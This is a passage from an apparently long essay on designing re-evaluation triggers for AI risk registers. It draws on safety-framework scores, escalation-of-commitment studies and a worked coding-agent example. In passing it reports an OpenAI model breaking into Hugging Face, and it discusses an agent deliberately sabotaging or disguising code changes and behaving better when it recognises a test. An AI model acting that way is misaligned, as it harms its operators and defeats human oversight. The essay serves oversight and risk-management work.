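The fullest evidence on wording in AI policies comes from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Researchers from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". The last column of the table combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

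| Part of the policy | Median | Best company | Best of every company combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks, including thresholds | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical capability thresholds. Most used expressions such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help would count as meaningful. OpenAI was a partial exception because it defines one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement as a generational advance in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

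Standards for safeguards were even vaguer. No company specified a measurable one, such as the highest acceptable success rate for jailbreaks, so two people could agree that a model had crossed a threshold but have no way to settle whether the company had done enough about it.

The study scored companies' written policies, not whether the companies followed them. Anthropic got 100% for specifying how often it would test its models, although it had missed its own testing deadline in 2024 and then doubled the interval between tests. The study used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

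In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to what five companies' policies leave out, and insert the words they think are missing. Google DeepMind, for example, described what it would do with models "reaching" a critical level, and they changed this to models "assessed as" reaching it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the critique on its website but presents it as the three writers' own view.

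As Bengio and colleagues warned in 2024, tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous ability. Collman and colleagues found no company with a process for estimating how often its tests would miss one, and none that stated how much risk it would accept with its safeguards in place.

They also doubt that any list of dangerous abilities can be complete. Deep practical knowledge of biology, a very strong ability to learn new skills, or a very strong ability to plan and delegate might each be enough for a model to help engineer a pathogen. Even a clear threshold for biological knowledge would miss a model that reached the same result by planning.

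Their point about tests doesn't depend on their view that disaster is likely. Their demand for numerical risk estimates is harder to assess. They accept that an estimate may be a guess, and a company could publish a reassuring guess as easily as a reassuring sentence. They also hold up NASA as an organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the limits at which it would stop, which is an awkward example given the Shuttle disasters. Their review of OpenAI used its 2023 policy, which the company replaced in April 2025.

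### Precise limits that failed

Triggers can fail even when they are worded precisely, which suggests that vague wording is not the main problem. Managers at the US tax agency missed a quarterly deadline for 19 of their 20 accepted risks. JPMorgan's limits were in dollars, and the chief executive knew about the bankwide breach within days. Hospital staff had a chart that showed them when to call for help, but usually did not.

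Companies can also remove a precise limit before it binds them. According to the SaferAI researchers, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its safety policy. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded those thresholds. The final policy, published in August, left them out. xAI did not override a trigger, because the draft was never in force.

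Clear wording still helps. An auditor could count the tax agency's late reviews because the rule specified how often they were due, but nobody has been able to settle whether OpenAI broke its rule on GPT-5.3-Codex. A precise limit also forces people who want to continue to do something visible, such as approving a higher limit, whereas they can get past a vague one just by interpreting it generously.

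### Detection gaps

Sometimes nobody is measuring the risk. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for eleven months in its contractors' system before anyone noticed. OpenAI was not monitoring every training run in which a model could use tools, and one of its models broke into Hugging Face. Changes outside a company can also make an existing model riskier while its test scores stay the same. For example, attackers may become more skilled or find cheaper ways to get dangerous help from it. The SaferAI scores suggest that many companies do little to track such changes. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less in this area.

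An accurate measurement can also come too late. Thiokol found the worst O-ring damage eight weeks after the flight that caused it, and by then NASA had launched another shuttle. OpenAI's tests revealed GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability only after staff had used the model under weaker rules. Earlier inspections or tests would have helped in both cases.

They would not help with a poor proxy such as bank capital or training compute, because the figure arrives on schedule and looks fine.

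Detection gaps explain much of what went wrong with bank capital and training compute, but very little of what went wrong on the Australian hospital wards, where nurses had usually taken the vital signs on time. Some detection gaps were themselves partly a result of incentives. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office and Silicon Valley Bank both changed how they measured a risk when the existing measure was inconvenient.

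### Who bears the cost of declaring

The person best placed to declare that a trigger's condition has been met often bears the burden of what follows, as with the finance director and the old payroll server. The benefit goes largely to other people and is hard to see, because it is the absence of an accident.

A simple model shows why a costly consequence makes a declaration less likely. Suppose a manager thinks there is a probability *p* that a model, a machine or a portfolio has crossed a threshold. Declaring this costs the manager *C* in money, delay or reputation. If the threshold really has been crossed and the manager stays silent, there is a probability *q* that the silence comes to light, which costs the manager *L*. A manager who considers only these costs will declare when:

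*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*q* × *L*)

If exposure would hurt the manager ten times as much as declaring, and has a one-in-five chance of happening, the manager declares once *p* exceeds 0.5. If the harm from declaring then doubles and nothing else changes, *p* would have to exceed 1, so the manager would have no reason to declare even when certain.

Real managers also care about the people they might harm, and few do this calculation. But the model illustrates Karnofsky's argument that automatic, expensive consequences can distort the assessment that triggers them. In the model, a declaration also becomes more likely if silence is easier to discover, or if preparation makes the response cheaper. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. No other company they reviewed had made that promise, and Anthropic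 later dropped it.

The cases mostly fit this explanation. Four triggers worked on time with few caveats: the Thames review, Anthropic's weapons threshold, OpenAI's biology threshold and, by Google's account, the Gemini alert. Responding to them required little sacrifice at the time, because the expensive work lay decades ahead or because the company could prepare safeguards and still release its product. Avoiding the four overrides (the O-rings, OPM, JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank) would have required large sacrifices, and in each case the people who could move the limit were also responsible for the activity.

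GPT-6 Astra is the main exception. OpenAI declared that the model had crossed a threshold, even though this delayed its research at great cost. OpenAI made the declaration weeks after a public security breach, when keeping quiet about a model's hacking ability would have been unusually risky for the company.

Incentives explain less at the tax agency, where nobody had much to lose from a quarterly review, although nobody needed one. They also explain little about the bank capital rule, which gave regulators less discretion but relied on a figure that arrived late. Removing the power to override a trigger does not make it work if it relies on a poor measurement.

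### Escalation of commitment

People may also stand by a failing decision because they made it, even if they would lose nothing by changing course. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. A person can escalate while knowing that a project is failing, which distinguishes escalation from the normalization of deviance at NASA, where the standard for acceptable damage drifted.

The founding experiment, Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), suggested that people put more money into a failing choice when they are personally responsible for it. The finding has not held up well. Białek and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 365 people and found no escalation, since participants invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support.

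Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested 123 employees of an engineering firm who had managerial experience. Each read that the firm had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget trying to win a sale that would probably go to a competitor. They could stop, or risk the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000. Continuing carried an expected loss of $80,000, compared with a certain loss of $60,000 from stopping.

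The researchers asked half the employees to imagine that they had approved the spending themselves, and the other half to imagine that a predecessor had. They also told half of each group that the approver had shown good judgement, and the rest that the approver had shown poor judgement. The table shows how many chose to continue.

| | Told the judgement was good | Told the judgement was poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
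| Approved the spending themselves | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Predecessor approved it | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Responsibility alone made little difference, with 50% continuing in the first group and 45% in the second. Reassurance made a large difference, but only to people who felt responsible. The researchers changed the wording of the choices along with the feedback, so reassurance may not explain the whole effect. The result is still a reason to worry about reviews like those before *Challenger*, in which managers kept hearing that the damage was within past experience.

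More information may not be much help to people who are responsible for a failing decision. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) found that they looked for the same information as everyone else but judged it in a way that favoured investing again.

### Rules and new decision makers

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports experiments in which senior executives showed a strong tendency to keep backing a failing product. The researchers tested five remedies. Neither better information nor having executives write their own stopping rule at launch helped much. The most effective remedies were a stopping rule fixed in advance and, slightly better, having a new person make the later decision. Neither removed the bias completely.

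This is discouraging for AI companies' voluntary thresholds, which partly resemble the rules executives wrote for themselves. The difference is that companies publish their thresholds, so outsiders can criticise a company that ignores them.

A minimum target can make people more likely to continue a failing project, even when someone else sets it. In *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021), business students read a case about a new car part that was selling badly. Some learned that its market share had to be at least 25%, and others had no such rule. The share then turned out to be 23.75%, just below the minimum. The students could still choose to continue, and 72.6% of those with the rule did so, compared with 50.8% of those without it.

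Liang also varied whether the students had launched the product themselves or taken it over from someone else.

| Share who continued | With the 25% rule | Without a rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launched the product themselves | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Took it over from someone else | 68.8% | 35.5% |

Without a rule, bringing in a new decision maker cut the share who continued by about 31 percentage points. With the rule, the difference was only eight points and could easily have arisen by chance. Liang argues that the minimum became a target in itself, so a small shortfall looked like near success. A second experiment, with a minimum of 10% and a result of 9.5%, showed a similar pattern, though the overall effect of the rule was weaker and only marginally significant.

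Liang's experiments suggest that an independent reviewer may be less independent than expected when a limit is only slightly exceeded, because the reviewer can also see the limit as almost met. But each group had only about 30 students, who had no real money at stake, and Liang tested only narrow misses. The experiments therefore do not show that stopping rules are useless, and Liang still recommends them.

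Making people answer for their decisions has weaker support. *Deescalation strategies* is an influential comparison of ways to reduce escalation, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not reproduce its accountability effects in 2021. *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment* adds that outside oversight and divided responsibility, the usual remedies, need substantial resources and can have harmful side effects.

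These experiments support separating the person who accepted a risk from the person who reviews it, but none placed an outside auditor in a working organisation, so they give no estimate of how many overrides an auditor would prevent. Few AI companies have written this separation into their policies. In the SaferAI study, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Yet a company that copied its competitors' best governance practices would have scored 75% on governance, far higher than the equivalent score for thresholds. Governance needs no new science, so the gap is probably due more to unwillingness than to lack of knowledge, although some companies may do more than they publish.

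### Were the overrides reasonable at the time?

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were, may make some of the overrides look more careless than they were. Anyone who knows that *Challenger* was lost can pick the O-ring memos out of thousands of documents, but a manager in 1985 had to weigh them against many other problems, most of which never led to a disaster.

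Suppose that one flight in 100 ends in disaster, that a certain warning comes before every disaster, and that the same warning also comes before one in five safe flights. An investigator who starts from the disasters finds the warning every time. For a manager who has just received the warning, the chance of disaster is:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.048

That is about one in 21. A manager who ignored the warning would usually seem to have been right.

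Some of the cases support this more generous view. In the ten-hospital study, none of the 55 patients who went without a prompt emergency review later had a cardiac arrest. JPMorgan's staff had an argument for their new risk model, and the bank found the spreadsheet error only later. The official who extended OPM's expired authorisations had a network to rebuild and too few people to do everything.

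But a trigger only requires people to look again, and they may still decide to go ahead. In the example, the warning makes disaster almost five times as likely as usual, which justifies a careful review even if the right decision afterwards is to fly. Hindsight also doesn't affect the tax agency's figures, because the auditors counted late reviews without starting from an accident. At NASA, Marshall wrote its rule on launch constraints in 1980, before hot gas had eroded an O-ring in flight, so we can check its managers' actions against that rule without knowing the outcome.

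Engineers' warnings are weaker evidence that an override was unreasonable than they appear, since engineers on large projects have also worried before safe flights. It is fairer to judge an override by what the person who made it examined at the time. By that test, the first O-ring waiver, which came with new test results, is easier to defend than the five that followed. JPMorgan's temporary increase in its bankwide limit is likewise easier to defend than the months it spent reporting a credit-spread limit that nobody enforced. At the tax agency, officials could not produce the costs or technical reasons behind most of the decisions that auditors queried in 2014, so nobody can tell which of those were reasonable.

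## Designing re-evaluation triggers for an AI risk register

Officials at the tax agency could have defended more of their decisions if the register had required them to record their reasons. An entry can also specify, before anyone is under pressure, who measures a risk, who declares a threshold met and who may change the threshold. There is little research on how best to do this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) covers each stage from planning to mitigation but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the task manageable. The case for most of the fields an entry needs therefore comes from organisations that lacked them. Their experience is good evidence that these failures happen, but weaker evidence that adding a field to the register would prevent them.

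### Ten fields

| Field | What goes wrong without it | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk | People disagree about which events count | Limited: one clear case, though failures of this kind often go unrecorded |
| Reason for accepting it | Officials renew the decision without knowing why anyone made it | Moderate: the 2014 tax agency audit |
| Assumption behind the reason | The reason lapses and nobody notices | Moderate: the Thames plan, with no rival plan for comparison |
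| Measure | Nobody measures the risk, or the proxy is poor | Strong: bank capital and training compute |
| Threshold | Each reader draws the line in a different place | Moderate: precise limits helped auditors, but managers still broke them |
| Who measures | The risk owner picks a flattering measure | Moderate: JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank |
| Who declares | People notice and stay silent | Strong for the failure, weak for the remedy: hospital wards |
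| Deadline | The review comes late or never | Strong: 19 of 20 accepted risks at the tax agency |
| What happens if nobody acts | The deadline passes without consequences | Moderate: OPM's expired authorisations |
| Who may change the threshold | The person in breach raises the limit | Moderate: four overrides, and experiments with new decision makers |

The reason for accepting a risk is easy to confuse with the assumption behind it. The finance director's reason for accepting the old payroll server depended on the assumption that attackers could reach it only through the firewall. If a technician later connects the server to a supplier's network, that assumption becomes false, but the reason still looks sound, and nobody could tell from the count of blocked attempts that anything had changed.

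Naming the person who declares that a trigger has fired may achieve little by itself. Hospital staff knew they were supposed to call the emergency team and usually didn't. The field for what happens if nobody acts partly addresses this, because the default it records takes effect when the named person stays silent.

### Key risk indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose a trigger's measure and threshold. It pairs key risk indicators with key control indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a matching one. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking test, requires a specified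 level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

That last figure is the risk tolerance, the amount of risk the company has agreed not to exceed. Any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. A company that cannot meet the control threshold must stop development until it can. Campos and colleagues also want companies to track external indicators, such as how much criminals are using language models.

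They concede that linking a test score to a probability of harm is still hard, so the numbers in an entry will often be informed guesses. These guesses are still useful because later evidence can show that they were wrong.

They suggest that the register record the risk owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards, both kinds of indicator, the mapping between them, and an action plan with timelines. These fields cover the measure and the threshold better than the NIST template does, but there is no separate field for the assumption, the person who declares, or the person who may change the threshold.

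### A weak entry for a coding agent

Suppose a company's AI coding agent makes 2,000 changes a week to internal software. The agent can merge its changes into the working code, and engineers read 5% of them. A typical entry in the company's risk register might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Risk | The AI agent may introduce faulty code |
| Reason | It saves engineering time, and engineers review a sample |
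| Owner | Vice president of engineering |
| Review | Every year, or if the agent's capabilities change significantly |

Nothing in the entry is false, but the vice president who would decide what "significantly" means also benefits most from the agent. The entry doesn't specify how many faults the company expects, so no number of faults could prove it wrong.

"Engineers review a sample" is also an assumption, and it can stop being true without anyone deciding to stop reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular public projects on GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% were reviewed only by AI agents. More than a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, and the paper counted remarks such as "thanks" as human review.

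Public projects are only a rough guide to a company with rules about review. In projects where both people and agents proposed changes, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' changes, about the same share as for people's changes. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of public projects that merged every agent-written change without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Still, a company's count of "reviewed" changes could easily include changes that one AI agent wrote and another approved.

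Review by AI agents alone would be a poor substitute for human review. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 proposed changes, developers merged 45% of those that only AI agents had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The agents may have reviewed worse proposals. But the researchers also looked at 98 agent-reviewed changes that developers had closed, and in about 60% of them, at most 30% of the review was useful signal.

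### A better entry

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Risk | The agent merges a serious fault, one that a reviewer would have blocked on security or reliability grounds, and nobody reads it first. The fault may be accidental or deliberate. |
| Reason | Reading the other 1,900 changes a week would take about eight full-time engineers. |
| Assumptions | About one change in 800 has a serious fault. Reviewers spot 70% of the serious faults they read. The agent cannot alter login code, payment code or its own permissions. |
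| Measures | Serious faults that people find in a random 5% of changes; the share of planted faults they catch; attempts to alter forbidden code |
| Thresholds (any one) | A third serious fault in a quarter; fewer than half of the planted faults caught; any attempt to alter forbidden code; any plan to change the agent's model or give it new tools |
| Who measures | The security team, which also draws the sample |
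| Who declares | The head of security or the internal auditor, without needing the other's agreement |
| Deadline | Two working days to declare, then ten to finish the reassessment |
| If nobody acts | The agent can still propose changes but cannot merge any that a person has not read. The same happens when the acceptance expires, after three months. |
| Who may change the thresholds | The chief risk officer and the head of security together, and never while a threshold is met |

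The estimate of eight engineers is based on ten minutes per change, or 317 hours of reading a week. If better tools reduce that time, the reason for accepting the risk weakens, and the next reviewer can see this.

The trigger for a new model or new tools resembles the EU code's rule on reassessing before a planned change.

The sample has to be random, so the security team draws it. In the public projects that merged some changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Developers apparently chose what to read by how risky it looked. That is a reasonable way to catch faults, but it can't show how common faults are in the changes they didn't read. Engineers at the imaginary company can read extra changes that look risky, as long as they count those separately from the random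 sample.

### What a 5% sample can detect

In a quarter of 13 weeks, the agent makes 26,000 changes and people read 1,300. If one change in 800 has a serious fault and reviewers spot 70% of those they read, they should find about one:

1,300 × (1 ÷ 800) × 0.7 ≈ 1.1

By chance they will still find three or more in about 11% of quarters. If the rate of serious faults rises to one in 170, they should find about 5.4 on average, and at least three in about 90% of quarters. A threshold of three therefore catches most large increases but would often miss smaller ones.

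On the same figures, one serious fault in 800 changes amounts to about 32 a quarter. Reviewers catch one, and the company has accepted the other 31, which enter its code because nobody read the change or the reviewer missed the fault. Someone signing the weak entry would not know this number. That many faults may be tolerable for internal software with good automatic tests, but the risk owner should know the number before accepting them.

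Reading a 5% sample of changes helps engineers measure the fault rate, but it catches too few faults to be much of a safeguard. Suppose the company tolerates 35 undetected faults a quarter and the fault rate doubles to one in 400 changes, or 65 faults a quarter. Engineers would then have to read about 66% of all changes to stay within the tolerance. As Campos and colleagues describe, a company can calculate how much control it needs from its tolerance and the level of risk.

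Sampling is also very unlikely to catch rare deliberate acts. If the agent sabotaged a single change, reviewers would have a 5% chance of reading it and a 3.5% chance of catching the sabotage, or less if the agent had disguised it well. For this danger, the entry relies mainly on blocking the agent's access to the most sensitive code and reassessing the risk after a single attempt to alter that code.

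### How often to look again

The review interval should depend on how fast the agent's abilities change. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR estimate that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Over *t* months it grows by a factor of:

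2^(*t* ÷ 3.6)

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with different assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The last column shows the effect of a 10% error in either direction.

| Time between reviews | Growth at METR's estimate | Growth if the doubling time is 10% longer or shorter |
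| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 8 to 13 |

Under the weak entry, a company could accept the risk of an agent that handles one-day tasks and find at the first annual review that its successor handles tasks that take two working weeks. The reviewers would be assessing a different risk from the one the company accepted.

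To choose a review interval, the company estimates how long its safeguards could withstand growth in the agent's time horizon, then subtracts the time it needs to respond, as the Thames planners subtract the lead time for building a wall. If the safeguards would still work for an agent with three times the time horizon, growth uses up that margin in 3.6 × log₂(3), or 5.7 months. Allowing two months to run a review and improve the safeguards leaves 3.7 months, so a quarterly review is about right. A company that needs four months to respond would have to start its next review after seven weeks, and would do better to prepare the safeguards in advance.

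This calculation gives a sensible default, but it doesn't measure risk. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes but also be better at hiding deliberate ones. Equal multiples also don't represent equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

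The trend may also exaggerate what agents can do in a particular company. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the task length extrapolated from METR's results is 33 times the length inside OpenAI and 41 times the length inside Google. At OpenAI, the length also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Performance varies by task too. In figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents working without help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model.

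A company with its own records should therefore use them to set the interval. If agents' abilities double every 7.2 months on its work, the same margin allows more than nine months between reviews. Without such records, METR's figure is safer, because overestimating the pace leads only to a few unnecessary reviews.

AI progress also comes in jumps. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra notes that METR's time-horizon estimate was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months later. A quarterly review could fall just before such a release, so the entry also requires a reassessment before any change of model.

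### The cost of false alarms

A sensitive trigger will often fire when nothing important has changed. Suppose a risk changes materially in 5% of quarters, and a trigger catches 90% of those changes but also fires in 10% of the other quarters. Over 1,000 quarters, the trigger would fire correctly about 45 times and falsely about 95 times.

| | Risk changed | Risk did not change | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
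| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are correct. Most of the false alarms come from the large number of quiet quarters, so even when a trigger tests well, two in three of its alarms can be false. Staff who don't expect this may conclude that the trigger is broken and stop responding to it.

A trigger is still worth having if only one in three of its alarms is correct. When an alarm fires, the probability that the risk has changed rises from 5% to 32%; when none fires, it falls to 0.6%. Reassessing after an alarm makes sense if missing a real change would cost more than about three times as much as the reassessment. At these rates, a company with 40 entries would get about 22 alarms a year. Adding one scheduled review per entry would bring the total to about 62 reassessments, compared with 160 if staff reassessed every entry every quarter.

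A quick second check can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 81% of the alarms it confirms will be real. But it will also dismiss some real ones, so the share of changes the company misses rises from 10% to 19%. That may be acceptable for a bug in an internal tool, but hardly for an agent that has tried to change its own permissions.

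The response to an alarm matters as much as the error rate. If every alarm shut the agent down, engineers would soon press for a higher threshold. Under the better entry, the agent can keep working during the reassessment and loses its permission to merge unread changes only if the reassessment is late. An attempt to alter forbidden code justifies suspending that permission immediately.

### Expiry by default

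Giving a risk acceptance an expiry date makes it end unless someone renews it, instead of continuing by default until someone reopens it. OPM's systems kept running after their authorisations expired, so the expiry had no practical effect.

Software can enforce an end date on a coding agent's permission to merge changes nobody has read. When the permission expires, the agent stops merging them, and nobody has to notice the date or confront the vice president of engineering. The people who want the agent back at full speed then have a reason to ask for the review, whereas nobody at the tax agency had one.

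The default must also be one the company can tolerate. OPM was unlikely ever to switch off systems that hosted most of its other systems. An agent that has to wait for human readers is slower but still useful, so managers are much less likely to cancel that restriction than a shutdown.

Managers could still extend every acceptance with one memo, as OPM's chief information officer did. The company can make this harder by requiring a separate renewal for each entry, with new measurements attached. It also needs an allowance for emergencies, since a permission might expire during an urgent repair. A single two-day extension, visible to the internal auditor, would cover most of these without becoming routine.

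Expiry by default is well founded, but there is little direct evidence for it. None of the earlier cases compares similar organisations with and without it. It also guarantees only that someone will sign a renewal, and a busy risk owner may sign without reviewing the risk.

### Letting an outsider declare

Campos and colleagues recommend separating the managers who make risk decisions from the executive who runs the risk process, and having auditors who report to the board. The better entry draws on both, and on SUBSAFE's separate control of waivers.

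Either of two people can declare a threshold met, so a real change is less likely to go undeclared. If each person catches 70% of real changes and raises a false alarm in 5% of quarters without one, and they judge independently, together they will catch 91% of real changes and raise a false alarm in just under 10% of quarters without one. In practice, two colleagues who read the same reports will often make the same mistake, so the gain is smaller. An auditor from outside the company is more likely to have good reasons to disagree.

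Outsiders can reach a verdict before a company does, as happened in November 2026. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic. After reading the public version, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic announced the same conclusion four days later. Cotra's conclusion may have been premature as well as correct, since the assessors had seen far more of the evidence and were still unsure.

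An outsider also doesn't bear the consequences of a false alarm, so they may be too quick to raise one. An outsider's declaration should therefore require the company to reassess the risk, but let it keep the agent if the evidence supports doing so.

Confidentiality is a harder problem because the evidence may be valuable to competitors. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the assessment, but METR had the right to disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust the assessor, but they know how much of the assessment depends on evidence they can't see.

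### Drills

In a drill, the company deliberately creates the trigger condition and observes the response. Once a quarter, the security team could insert 20 known faults into the changes that reviewers read, then remove them before the code runs. The team would record how many faults the reviewers caught, how long it took someone to declare a problem, and whether the agent's permission to merge unread changes could be withdrawn in practice.

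The drills test the assumption that reviewers spot 70% of serious faults. Ordinary sampling cannot test this because nobody knows what the reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 faults in one drill, the true rate could plausibly be between 46% and 88%. If four drills all give this result, the range narrows to roughly 59% to 80%.

Drills can also expose safeguards that have stopped working. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors. Sending a harmless request designed to trigger the filters through every system each month would probably have revealed this within weeks.

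The evidence for drills is mostly this kind of argument. Encouragement and training did little to raise call rates on the Australian wards, but a drill, unlike either, produces a measurement. It can't reproduce the pressure of a real alarm, when declaring that a trigger has fired might delay a product, so a good result shows that the procedure works but not whether people will use it.

### Publishing the record

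The company could keep a line for each time a condition came true, with these dates and decisions:

- when the condition came true, as far as anyone could later establish;
- when someone measured it and when someone declared it;
- when the reassessment finished, and what it decided;
- any change to the threshold or the measure, and who approved it.

The record should include conditions that staff discovered only afterwards, or it will leave out the worst failures. As in the hospital studies, the count also needs a time limit and a definition of what counts as one trigger.

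Campos and colleagues want AI companies to disclose their risks, how they govern them and any incidents. They don't ask for a record of triggers, but such a record would include the triggers that worked, which accident inquiries don't count. One company's figures would remain imprecise for years. If eight out of ten reassessments happened on time, that would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the records would be most useful if several companies kept them in the same form.

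Publication could also change when managers declare. In the earlier model of a manager deciding whether to declare, suppose a public record raised the chance of silence being discovered from one in five to one in two. The manager would then declare at a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5. But publication may also make declaring more embarrassing, and if declaring became twice as unpleasant, the threshold would rise to 0.4. Companies should therefore not treat a low number of alarms as a sign of good management.

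A company may reasonably refuse to publish details of weaknesses in its code. It could instead publish only the dates and outcomes, or show the full record to an auditor who can report whether anything important is missing.

### Paperwork, gaming and rigidity

Filling in ten fields for every risk would be too much work for a small team, and more fields would not have helped the tax agency's overstretched central team. The full entry is worthwhile for risks that could cause serious harm and whose assumptions could change within a year. For other risks, an owner, a reason and an expiry date are enough. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the analysis before a model's final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to cut it short. The same applies to an agent, because the thresholds are easiest to agree on before anyone depends on the agent.

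Gaming is harder to prevent. Reviewers might start calling serious faults minor, or engineers might set the agent to split its work into smaller changes. Twice as many changes with the same number of faults would halve the fault rate without making the code safer. Reviewers who still read 100 changes a week would then find half as many faults, so the entry requires the security team to sample a fixed share of changes. Planted faults help reveal when reviewers understate severity, because the security team has already settled how serious each one is. The drill tests the human reviewers and the agent need not know about it, which avoids the risk that the agent behaves better when it recognises a test.

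Neither precaution will stop a manager who is determined to keep the agent running. Separate control of the thresholds makes it harder to override them unnoticed, but two executives can still agree to override them.

The objection about rigidity is the most serious, because some thresholds will be wrong. Karnofsky's argument about AI companies applies to any organisation that writes down its limits before it understands the risk. A measure can also become less useful as models improve. When Cotra wrote about Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR's estimate of about 12 hours ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. If an entry had set its threshold at 24 hours, nobody could have determined whether the model had reached it.

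An entry can allow for this by counting a threshold as met whenever the estimate's range includes it. As the test becomes less informative, this rule produces more false alarms, which gives the company a reason to replace the test. The rule is one form of the safety margin that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends.

The register needs a separate rule for changing a measure, since JPMorgan escaped a breach by changing its own. The company could run the old and new measures side by side for a quarter and keep the old threshold in force until the quarter ends. If the results differ, someone other than the risk owner would have to explain why before the company adopts the new measure. This would delay some good-faith corrections by up to three months. The wait would apply only to loosening a limit, so the company could still tighten one immediately in an emergency.
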